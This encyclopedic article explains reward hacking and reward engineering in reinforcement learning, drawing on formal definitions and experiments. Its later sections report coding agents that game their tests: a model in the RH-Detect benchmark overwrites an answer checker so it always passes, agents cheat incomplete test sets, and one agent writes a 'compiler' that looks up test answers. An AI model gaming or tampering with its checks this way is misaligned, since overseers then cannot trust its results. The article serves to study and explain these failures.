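# Reward hacking and reward engineering in real-world reinforcement learning

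## Rewards, objectives and the gap between them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. A scoring rule gives the program a number after each action, and training adjusts the program to raise the total. Engineers have used the method to control robots, run data centres more efficiently and teach language models to write code. The scoring rule determines what the program learns to do. When the rule omits part of what its designer wanted, or measures it badly, the program can score well and still do the job badly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reward engineering is the work of designing, testing and revising the scoring rule so that high scores reflect good work.

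### Reward and return

The *agent* is the program that learns, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action*, and the action leads to a new state. The *reward function* assigns each step a number, the reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

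*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) introduces the subject with a small grid world. The agent moves one square at a time, and the reward function gives +10 for reaching the goal square and −1 for reaching any other square. The agent isn't shown a route, so it tries moves, and training makes the moves that led to higher total rewards more likely.

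The total has a name, the *return*, and it usually gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. A number between 0 and 1, the *discount factor* γ (gamma), sets how much less. If r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The agent gives distant rewards almost full weight when γ is close to 1 and considers little beyond the next step when γ is close to 0. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks with no natural end.

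Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach the goal by a route of four steps or a route of eight. The short route brings three penalties and then the prize:

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + (0.729 × 10) = 4.58

On the long route, the seven penalties add up to −5.217 and discounting reduces the prize of 10 to 4.783 by the eighth step, so the return is −0.434. An agent that wanders for ever without finding the goal gets −10. Without discounting, the short route would earn 7 and the long one 3. The short route has the higher return with or without discounting, so a learning algorithm that works will settle on it. When outcomes are partly random, the agent maximises its expected return.

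### The true objective and the proxy

In a toy grid, the designer may care only about the rewards of +10 and −1. But if the grid is the floor plan of a house and the agent is a delivery robot, the short route might cross a freshly painted floor. The designer would then much prefer the long route, but the short one still returns 4.58 because the reward function doesn't reflect that preference.

The *true objective* is what the designer wants. The *true reward* is that objective written as a reward, though designers often never write it down in full. The *proxy reward* is the reward they use in training. A *misspecification* is any difference between the true and proxy rewards that changes which behaviour ranks higher. Many differences are harmless. For example, doubling both numbers in the grid world doubles every return but doesn't change the ranking of routes.

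Designers use proxies because the true objective is seldom available, sometimes because nobody can measure it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, obedience to traffic law and many other factors. Many of these are hard to measure reliably, and someone would have to decide how much weight each gets. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, describe the same problem in software, where a program can compile but fail its tests, pass its tests but contain a security flaw, or behave correctly but be very hard to read.

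In other cases the designer can measure success, but success is too rare to learn from. Passing the tests is the most faithful signal available for an agent that writes code, but an agent whose early attempts all fail gets the same result every time and has nothing to learn from. Some systems therefore give partial credit. Masud and colleagues describe PPO-Coder, a 2023 method that adds a reward for structural similarity to a known solution. Running the tests of a whole software repository also takes a lot of computation, so a system called SWE-RL replaces them with a rule that scores similarity. Both similarity rewards make learning easier, but code that scores well on them may not work.

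Designers also often leave out part of what they want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to leave out because people take them for granted when they ask someone to stack two blocks.

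Designers can train a *reward model*, a reward function learned from human or machine judgements, instead of writing the reward by hand. This helps because recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying one. But a reward model is still a proxy, and its errors come from flaws in the judgements it was trained on or from situations unlike those the judges saw.

### What counts as reward hacking

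Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails or harms the true objective. The flipped Lego block is a clear example. Krakovna and colleagues call this *specification gaming* and compare it to a student who copies homework answers for marks without learning the material.

This definition is good enough for recognising examples, but it leaves open how bad the result has to be, and how good the proxy had to be in the first place. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and it concerns the two reward functions, whatever a particular agent goes on to do. A proxy and a true reward form a *hackable* pair if there are two policies such that the first has the higher expected return under the proxy and the second has the higher expected return under the true reward. In symbols, with J standing for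 expected return, the pair is hackable if policies π and π′ exist for which

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, and this is the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the proxy and true reward are not a hackable pair. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen under the proxy (1 to 0) but lower under the true reward (1 to 2).

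Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any policy, including policies that pick actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards scores every policy equally. Nearly every proxy in practical use is hackable by this definition, so a designer cannot use the label to predict which proxies will cause trouble.

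Laidlaw and colleagues find the strict definition too restrictive, since hardly any practical proxy could meet it, and propose a looser one. They still want a standard for what counts as a reasonable proxy, which the everyday definition lacks. For example, training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy. They also want a threshold for hacking, because a mediocre result is not obviously a hacked one. They define both using a *reference policy*, a known and acceptable way of behaving (their own term is "base policy"). A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy achieves.

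In their traffic example, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers, and the true objective is to keep total commuting time low. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the cars are trained on average speed alone, that correlation breaks down and commutes take longer than under ordinary driving.

This definition fits how designers choose rewards, since they usually have some normal range of behaviour in mind. Its weakness is that whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy never manages to stack a block, an agent that flips one over does no worse at stacking, so the flip would not count as hacking, though it still would under the everyday definition.

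### Failures that look similar

Bad behaviour can result from reward hacking or from a failure of the learning algorithm. A grid-world agent that takes twenty steps to find the goal earns a return of about −7.3. The reward function scores this behaviour as poor, so the fault lies in the training. The Lego agent, by contrast, had learned to collect its reward. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm.

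The two problems interact, though. Reinforcement learning often settles on policies much worse than the best available, and a weak algorithm may never find an exploit that a stronger one would. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel when optimisation improved, and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A reward function that has caused no trouble so far may therefore still be exploited by a better agent.

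*Reward tampering* is harder to separate from hacking. Standard accounts of reinforcement learning assume that reward is calculated outside the agent and beyond its control. A tampering agent violates that assumption. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward that the designer intended from the reward that the agent observes, and describe two ways an agent can make them differ. In their example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, earning a point for each diamond in the goal area and losing one for each rock. The agent would be tampering with the reward function if it altered the scoring program so that rocks earned points, and with the function's input if it gave the program false information about the grid. They do not count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly written reward function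 without changing it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also distinguishes reward gaming from tampering, because a more accurate reward can in principle fix gaming, whereas tampering may require more secure software and hardware. Skalse and colleagues, by contrast, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle rule out tampering wherever the state records its effects.

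*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, also lists tampering as one of five forms of hacking. In its example, a model that has to solve a puzzle called Countdown can edit the file that checks the answer, and it replaces the checking function with one that always passes. But the benchmark puts modifying tests in a separate category, "evaluation gaming". The two are hard to tell apart when the grader is a file that the agent can edit. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but a coding agent needs little more than write access. The distinction is still worth keeping because rewriting the reward doesn't help if the agent can still change the grader.

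An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

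Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a starker case in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used an incorrect order, the agent kept following it even as its reward became increasingly negative. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" only when the agent remains competent. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which they classed as a capability failure.

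In both experiments the reward function gave the bad behaviour a low score, which is the opposite of what happens in reward hacking. Rewriting the reward would not have helped, but more varied training did. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in new levels. Whether such failures count as specification errors depends on how the term is used. Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and on that view, training only on levels with the coin at the end is a specification error.

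### Reward engineering and reward shaping

Authors disagree on what to call the work of designing and adjusting rewards. Ibrahim and colleagues use two schemes in a single article. In their introduction, reward engineering creates the reward function, and reward shaping then adjusts it to speed learning without changing which policy is best. Their background section describes shaping as the most common name for the whole family of methods, and engineering as a broader set of techniques that includes designing a reward from scratch or having another algorithm design it. Masud and colleagues use "reward engineering" for every choice about where a reward comes from, how often the agent receives it and how to combine several signals, and "shaping" for the auxiliary signals added to the main one.

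The broad sense of reward engineering is more useful because testing and revising a reward matter as much as writing it. Reward shaping is one part of that work. It adds extra rewards to speed up learning, ideally without changing which policy is best. One mathematical form, potential-based shaping, guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but extra rewards in general do not. In a well-known boat-racing game, the agent learned from extra rewards to circle instead of finishing the race. A claim that shaping is safe may therefore hold only for the potential-based form.

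A wrong reward in a game does little harm, since the designer can watch the agent misbehave, edit the reward and start again. A car or an industrial controller acts on people and equipment that no one can reset. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that hides clutter under the table to make a room look tidy. That is an inconvenience, but the same kind of mismatch in the control of a fusion reactor could be much more serious.

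## Why an incomplete reward produces unintended behaviour

Training gives no weight to outcomes that the reward omits. The reward is a proxy for the true objective, and the two agree only across the behaviour that the designer has seen. Training searches well beyond that behaviour for higher scores, so it tends to find behaviour on which the two disagree. Reward hacking can therefore occur even with a sound learning algorithm and an ordinary task.

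### How training finds the gap

The delivery robot described earlier loses a point for each square it crosses on the way to the goal, painted or not. Leaving wet paint out of the reward has the same effect as including it with a weight of zero, even though the designer never decided that the paint was unimportant. The robot will therefore cross the paint to save a single step. In general, an agent will sacrifice any amount of an omitted outcome for the smallest gain in one that the reward counts.

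The damage is worst when rewarded and omitted outcomes compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a theorem about this case, in which the designer cares about several attributes of the world but the proxy rises with only some of them. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the agent can trade whatever remains of it for more of a rewarded one. As Skalse and colleagues note, the result assumes that each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last and takes more resources to obtain. An omitted outcome that takes no resources to preserve may survive by luck.

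Designers choose proxies that usually correlate with what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or programs start aiming for it. When a robot arm grips and lifts a block, for example, the block's bottom face is high. Once that height became the reward, an agent could earn it by flipping the block instead of lifting it.

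*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why true reward often rises before it falls as an agent optimises a proxy. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The frequencies an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and each reward function points in one direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first almost always raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can gain more proxy reward only by moving along that face, which can lower the true reward.

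To estimate how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them, and optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the pattern was common but far from universal in this setting. That rate may not hold for rewards that engineers write, because the experiments used randomly generated rewards in small environments.

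### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

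The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Krakovna and colleagues class the points for targets as badly designed shaping, but the points came with the game and were not added by OpenAI to guide the agent. Human players already knew they were in a race. Dharna and colleagues instead conclude that nobody could have found the fault by studying the reward alone. If the targets had been in slightly different places, or if there had been no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle.

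### Flawed scoring and flawed environments

OpenAI suggested letting people judge the agent's behaviour as one remedy, but an experiment published in 2017 exposed a weakness in that idea. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand, all from a single angle, and chose the clip in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

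Dharna and colleagues include this case in their collection of 26, which represents the work of more than 100 researchers. They separate failures where the score was wrong from those where the environment allowed something its designers had not expected. They picked the cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows how varied the failures are but not how common they are.

Several of the scoring failures resemble the lagoon example. In a set of combat tasks based on the game StarCraft II, the reward counted damage to enemy units and their shields. One type of enemy regrows its shields, so the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. In Pokémon Red, the programmer Peter Whidden tried to encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stopped in the starting town near some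 animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

Flaws in the environment can lead to unintended behaviour even when the score describes the goal accurately. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. In early versions the playground had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the space, the seekers learned to climb on boxes and ride them over the hiders' barricades, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. In another experiment, an agent practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, but these exploited errors in the network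 and would usually fail in the real game.

Whether a failure counts as an environmental flaw or a scoring flaw depends partly on how the researchers choose to fix it. Some of the StarCraft agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in opponent program then took over their units and fought competently. Dharna and colleagues list this as an environmental flaw because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary. They add that it would have counted as a scoring flaw if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

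Physical environments have loopholes too. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the ones that score best, to build an oscillator from real electronic components. The best-scoring circuit was a radio receiver rather than a stable oscillator. It amplified signals from nearby computers that looked steady over the two milliseconds in which the test sampled them. Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators because they come from false assumptions about how the world works, and a designer can make such an assumption about a real traffic system as easily as about a physics engine.

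### Why reading the reward is not enough

A small calculation shows how much depends on things outside the reward function. Suppose an agent can circle past a target that pays 1 every third step for ever. Alternatively, it can head for a finish line that pays 10 at step 12 and ends the run. Multiply a reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. (The formula in the previous section would use γᵗ⁻¹, which divides both returns by γ and leaves their order unchanged.) The returns are

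loop: γ³ + γ⁶ + γ⁹ + … = γ³ / (1 − γ³)

finish: 10γ¹²

| Discount factor γ | Return from looping | Return from finishing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.59 | 1.42 | loop |
| 0.9 | 2.69 | 2.82 | finish |
| 0.99 | 32.7 | 8.9 | loop |

The reward function is the same in every row. Finishing is the better policy only when γ lies between about 0.88 and 0.93, although someone who read "1 for the target, 10 for finishing" would reasonably expect the agent to finish. With a lower discount factor, the finish line is too far away to be worth much. With a higher one, the repeated small rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing. Karwowski and colleagues found that short-sighted agents suffered less from Goodhart's law. Here, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 does make finishing the better policy, but lowering it further to 0.85 makes finishing the worse policy again.

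The layout matters as much as the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a target that never reappears adds 0.97 to the return once, and finishing is clearly better. A larger prize can also make finishing better, but it would have to exceed about 37 at a γ of 0.99 and about 337 at 0.999. Giving the target's reward only once makes finishing better at all of these settings.

A designer who could calculate every return still could not always predict what training will produce. At a discount factor of 0.9, looping earns only about 5% less than finishing, and the agent has to estimate both returns from experience. An agent that begins by moving at random is also likely to hit the target long before it first reaches the finish, so it may settle into the loop without learning that finishing earns more.

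When several policies score the same, the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. In the cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues, the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, so a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom scores 2 whether or not it also cleans the kitchen. Which policy it learns depends on incidental details of training, such as its random starting values, the order of its experiences and anything it learned beforehand.

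In OpenAI's work on the building game Minecraft, an agent's earlier learning affected whether it exploited a bug. The bug allowed an item to appear in the player's inventory without the player making it, and the reward function counted the item as real. Two agents had the same reward and the same bug available. The agent that started from a general model of human play learned to exploit the bug and never made the tools it needed to progress. The agent that started from a model of the opening minutes of human games, when players nearly always make basic tools, did not exploit it.

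### How more capable agents behave

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that better algorithms need better specifications. A case from the dungeon game NetHack fits this argument. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. An agent trained with a new method achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate, but the researchers then found that it was staying on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, then waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Agents trained with earlier methods had never discovered this, and the researchers suspected that the new agent did because it explored more effectively.

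In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the argument systematically in four simulated environments. In the first, an agent controls a few cars among many human-driven ones. In the second, it sets the level of social distancing in a city during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the third, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river. In the fourth, a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote a true reward for each environment and nine faulty proxies in all, then trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards.

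The proxies fall into three kinds. A *misweighting* includes the right outcomes but gives them the wrong relative importance. An *ontological* misspecification uses the wrong concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A misspecification of *scope* measures the right thing in too few places. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

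| Environment | True objective | Proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
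| COVID-19 | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Same | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | High score, smooth movement | Penalises rough movement too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

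The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, proxy reward generally rose, but true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell with one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four that used the wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference may arise because a reward that gives an outcome too little weight still gives the agent some reason to protect it.

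In four cases the true reward dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*, and the agent's behaviour usually changed qualitatively at the same point. In a simulation of cars joining a highway, the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks joined the traffic and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never joined. This raised average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it also raised average commuting time, because the stopped cars never arrived. The behaviour of the smaller agents gave no warning of this change.

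Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability. Training for longer on the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, whereas larger networks had not lowered it with that proxy. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly level while the true reward declined, so a designer watching the proxy would have missed the decline. More accurate information about infections slightly lowered the true reward in the pandemic simulation.

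In most cases, the faulty proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, both early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward, though the correlation was weaker later on. Of the four environments tested, only the highway merge with average speed as its proxy showed a negative correlation. Checking that a proxy correlates with the true objective is therefore informative, but it doesn't show that the proxy is safe to optimise.

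Whether some of the five cases count as failures depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin case, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who cannot easily afford treatment, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices the safer treatment costs more overall, though a doctor might well prefer it. The pandemic agent kept both infections and average restrictions low by acting early, and it failed only because the true reward included a political penalty for imposing rules before people could see the need for them. The highway case is the strongest example of the five, since hardly anyone would accept a car that never leaves the slip road.

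The researchers then tested whether a program could spot the bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy with a trusted one, a smaller network known to behave acceptably, by measuring how differently the two would act in the same situations. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 88.9%, on traffic passing through a bottleneck, but the same detector scored 45.2% on the pandemic simulation, slightly worse than guessing. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic simulation but 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer would not know in advance which to trust.

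### What later work confirmed and changed

Later studies have found the same rise and fall in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests that they could also cheat. The reward kept climbing, while performance on a complete set of tests improved for a time and then collapsed. Size mattered, much as Pan and colleagues had reported. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rarely cheated, whereas models with 7 and 14 billion often did.

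*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines methods that apply a proxy reward when a trained model is choosing its answers. It shows mathematically that, under mild assumptions, applying the proxy more strongly either moves true reward in one direction throughout or makes it change direction exactly once. Where true reward rises first and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the *hacking threshold*. The result does not cover training in general, where a policy may change in less orderly ways.

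*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for more capable models and larger for longer tasks. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those needing more than 25,000.

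These results conflict with those of Pan and colleagues less than they seem to. On the highway, a car that joined the traffic could not score as well as one that stayed put, however skilfully it drove. But a correct program passes the visible tests as easily as a fraudulent one, so a better programmer has less need to cheat. The gap in *SpecBench* also includes failures that aren't hacking. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the tests, which is plainly hacking, but others wrote features that worked separately and broke when combined, as a struggling human programmer might.

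Task difficulty matters for the same reason. In the experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models in training solved problems legitimately for a period, then often returned to hacking. With easier problems, one of two small models never returned to hacking, but the other still did. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, lowering the cap in stages from 50 to 10. This reduced the reward available from legitimate solutions but left the reward for hacking unchanged, and the lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

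These studies suggest that greater capability increases reward hacking mainly when an exploit earns more reward than doing the task as intended, or when the intended task is still too hard for the agent. A designer therefore needs to know both whether a loophole exists and how much reward a policy can earn without using it.

### Whether any proxy is certain to be safe

When the agent can choose from all policies, a designer can almost never avoid these problems by finding a proxy that cannot mislead. This follows from the theorem of Skalse and colleagues described in the previous section.

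The cleaning robot example shows why that condition matters. If the proxy ignores the kitchen and every clean room is truly worth 1, no conflict arises as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Conflict can arise once the robot may act at random. For example, policy A always cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten.

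| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The two rewards now rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. When a policy can choose actions randomly, its probabilities can be adjusted by tiny amounts, and eventually an adjustment makes the policy better under one reward and worse under the other. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, in which the agent can vary its probabilities slightly in every direction. Restricting the agent to policies that score almost as well as possible, or to policies that are nearly predictable, doesn't help because both sets still allow small variations.

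The result changes when the agent has only a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random in an environment with finitely many states and actions. As long as the policies on the list don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without scoring them all equally. Designers still have to choose the proxy carefully, because a proxy that is unhackable for one true reward can be hackable for another. Suppose the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

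A hackable proxy can still be useful. A proxy counts as hackable if any misranked pair exists, regardless of how large the loss is or how likely training is to produce it. In the example with policies A and B, a robot that fully maximises the proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom. Its true reward is at least 2, which is better than either policy in the table. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". One response is the looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, based on correlation under a reference policy. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee from the reward function alone, so any assurance has to come from limits on the policies available to the agent or on how hard training optimises the proxy.

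### When rewarding the means defeats the end

Designers often add a small reward for a useful intermediate step, assuming that a small error can do only a little harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a three-state environment in which that assumption fails completely. The waiting state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1 and the goal gives a large reward M. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the waiting state reaches the intermediate state with a small probability ε (epsilon). From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state. Performance is the average reward per step over an endless run.

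Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps waiting, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

A designer might add a reward of 5 for the intermediate state to encourage progress. Under this proxy, always moving on earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there forever and get the worst possible true reward. Any intermediate reward above 0.99, less than a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, is enough to cause this.

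The general result uses the *value* of a state, which measures the rewards that an agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to its long-run average. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates the two when, apart from changes of scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

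with β (beta) greater than 0 and at most 1. They prove that however small β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce an agent that earns −1 per step.

This confusion can enter a reward model by accident. When people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a common method of learning rewards assumes that they judge only what happens within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves in this forward-looking way, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

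They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can only rarely reach the most rewarding states, and it can return any number of times to states that are valuable as steps towards them but give well below-average reward. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. In experiments from 2018, an agent with a learned reward had to cross a ladder and collect a key, which completed the level and ended the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it received the learned reward for being close to the key.

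The proof covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most learned rewards. Nobody has measured how often practical tasks meet the two conditions. A designer can still check a particular task for them by asking whether the agent could keep collecting the intermediate reward without reaching the goal.

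## What surveys of reward engineering report

The experiments described so far show how reward hacking arises, but most used games, simulators or small artificial environments. Surveys of published work cover many more applications, so they might show how often rewards go wrong in practice and which design methods help. The broadest, a 2024 review by Ibrahim and colleagues, covers reward design for robots, vehicles and other control systems. Others go deeper into one field, such as driving or software, or into one kind of reward.

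### How the broadest review chose its papers

Ibrahim and colleagues followed PRISMA 2020, a standard set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. They searched several databases for combinations of terms such as "reward shaping", "reward engineering" and "control systems". They included papers published in English between 1999 and 2024 that applied reward shaping to an AI-based control system and reported empirical results. Filtering and manual review left 55 papers.

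Four influential works were exempted from the requirement for empirical results. Two of them take opposing positions on whether a single number can express everything an agent should pursue. "Reward Is Enough" proposes that maximizing a single reward could by itself produce abilities such as language and social intelligence. "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" replies that complex or ethical goals need several numbers, each tracking a different aspect of success.

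The selection is hard to check. The article cites more than 100 works without marking which are the 55, and it mentions a quality assessment without giving the questions or results. It also discusses an exploration algorithm called UCBVI and notes that the UCBVI paper provides no empirical results, yet UCBVI is not one of the four exceptions. The search terms may also favor successful results, because people who write about "reward shaping" are often proposing a technique and are more likely to publish it if it worked.

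The review lists seven pitfalls in reward design:

- *Sparse rewards* arrive too rarely or too late, which slows learning.
- *Deceptive rewards* encourage easy solutions that don't serve the true objective.
- *Reward hacking* exploits loopholes in the reward function.
- *Unintended consequences* come from complicated interactions between the agent and its environment.
- *Misalignment* means that the reward does not encourage the behaviour the designer wants.
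- *Complexity* makes a reward with many parts hard to design and interpret.
- *Difficulty of evaluation* means that designers struggle to judge objectively whether a reward is any good.

Deceptive rewards, reward hacking, unintended consequences and misalignment overlap so much that the boat race example fits all four. The list doesn't include how often each pitfall occurs, so a designer can't use it to decide which one to worry about most.

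### Techniques and their reported gains

Most of the review is a catalogue of techniques. The table lists the main families, with the gains and weaknesses that Ibrahim and colleagues report.

| Family | What it adds | Where researchers tested it | Reported gain | Stated weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned internal rewards | A second reward that the agent adjusts as it learns | Atari games, simulated robots | Beat agents that had only the original reward | Needs careful tuning |
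| Demonstrations | Human examples in the training data | A robot arm inserting a plastic clip | Faster learning without a handcrafted reward | Needs good demonstrations; hard to extend to many tasks |
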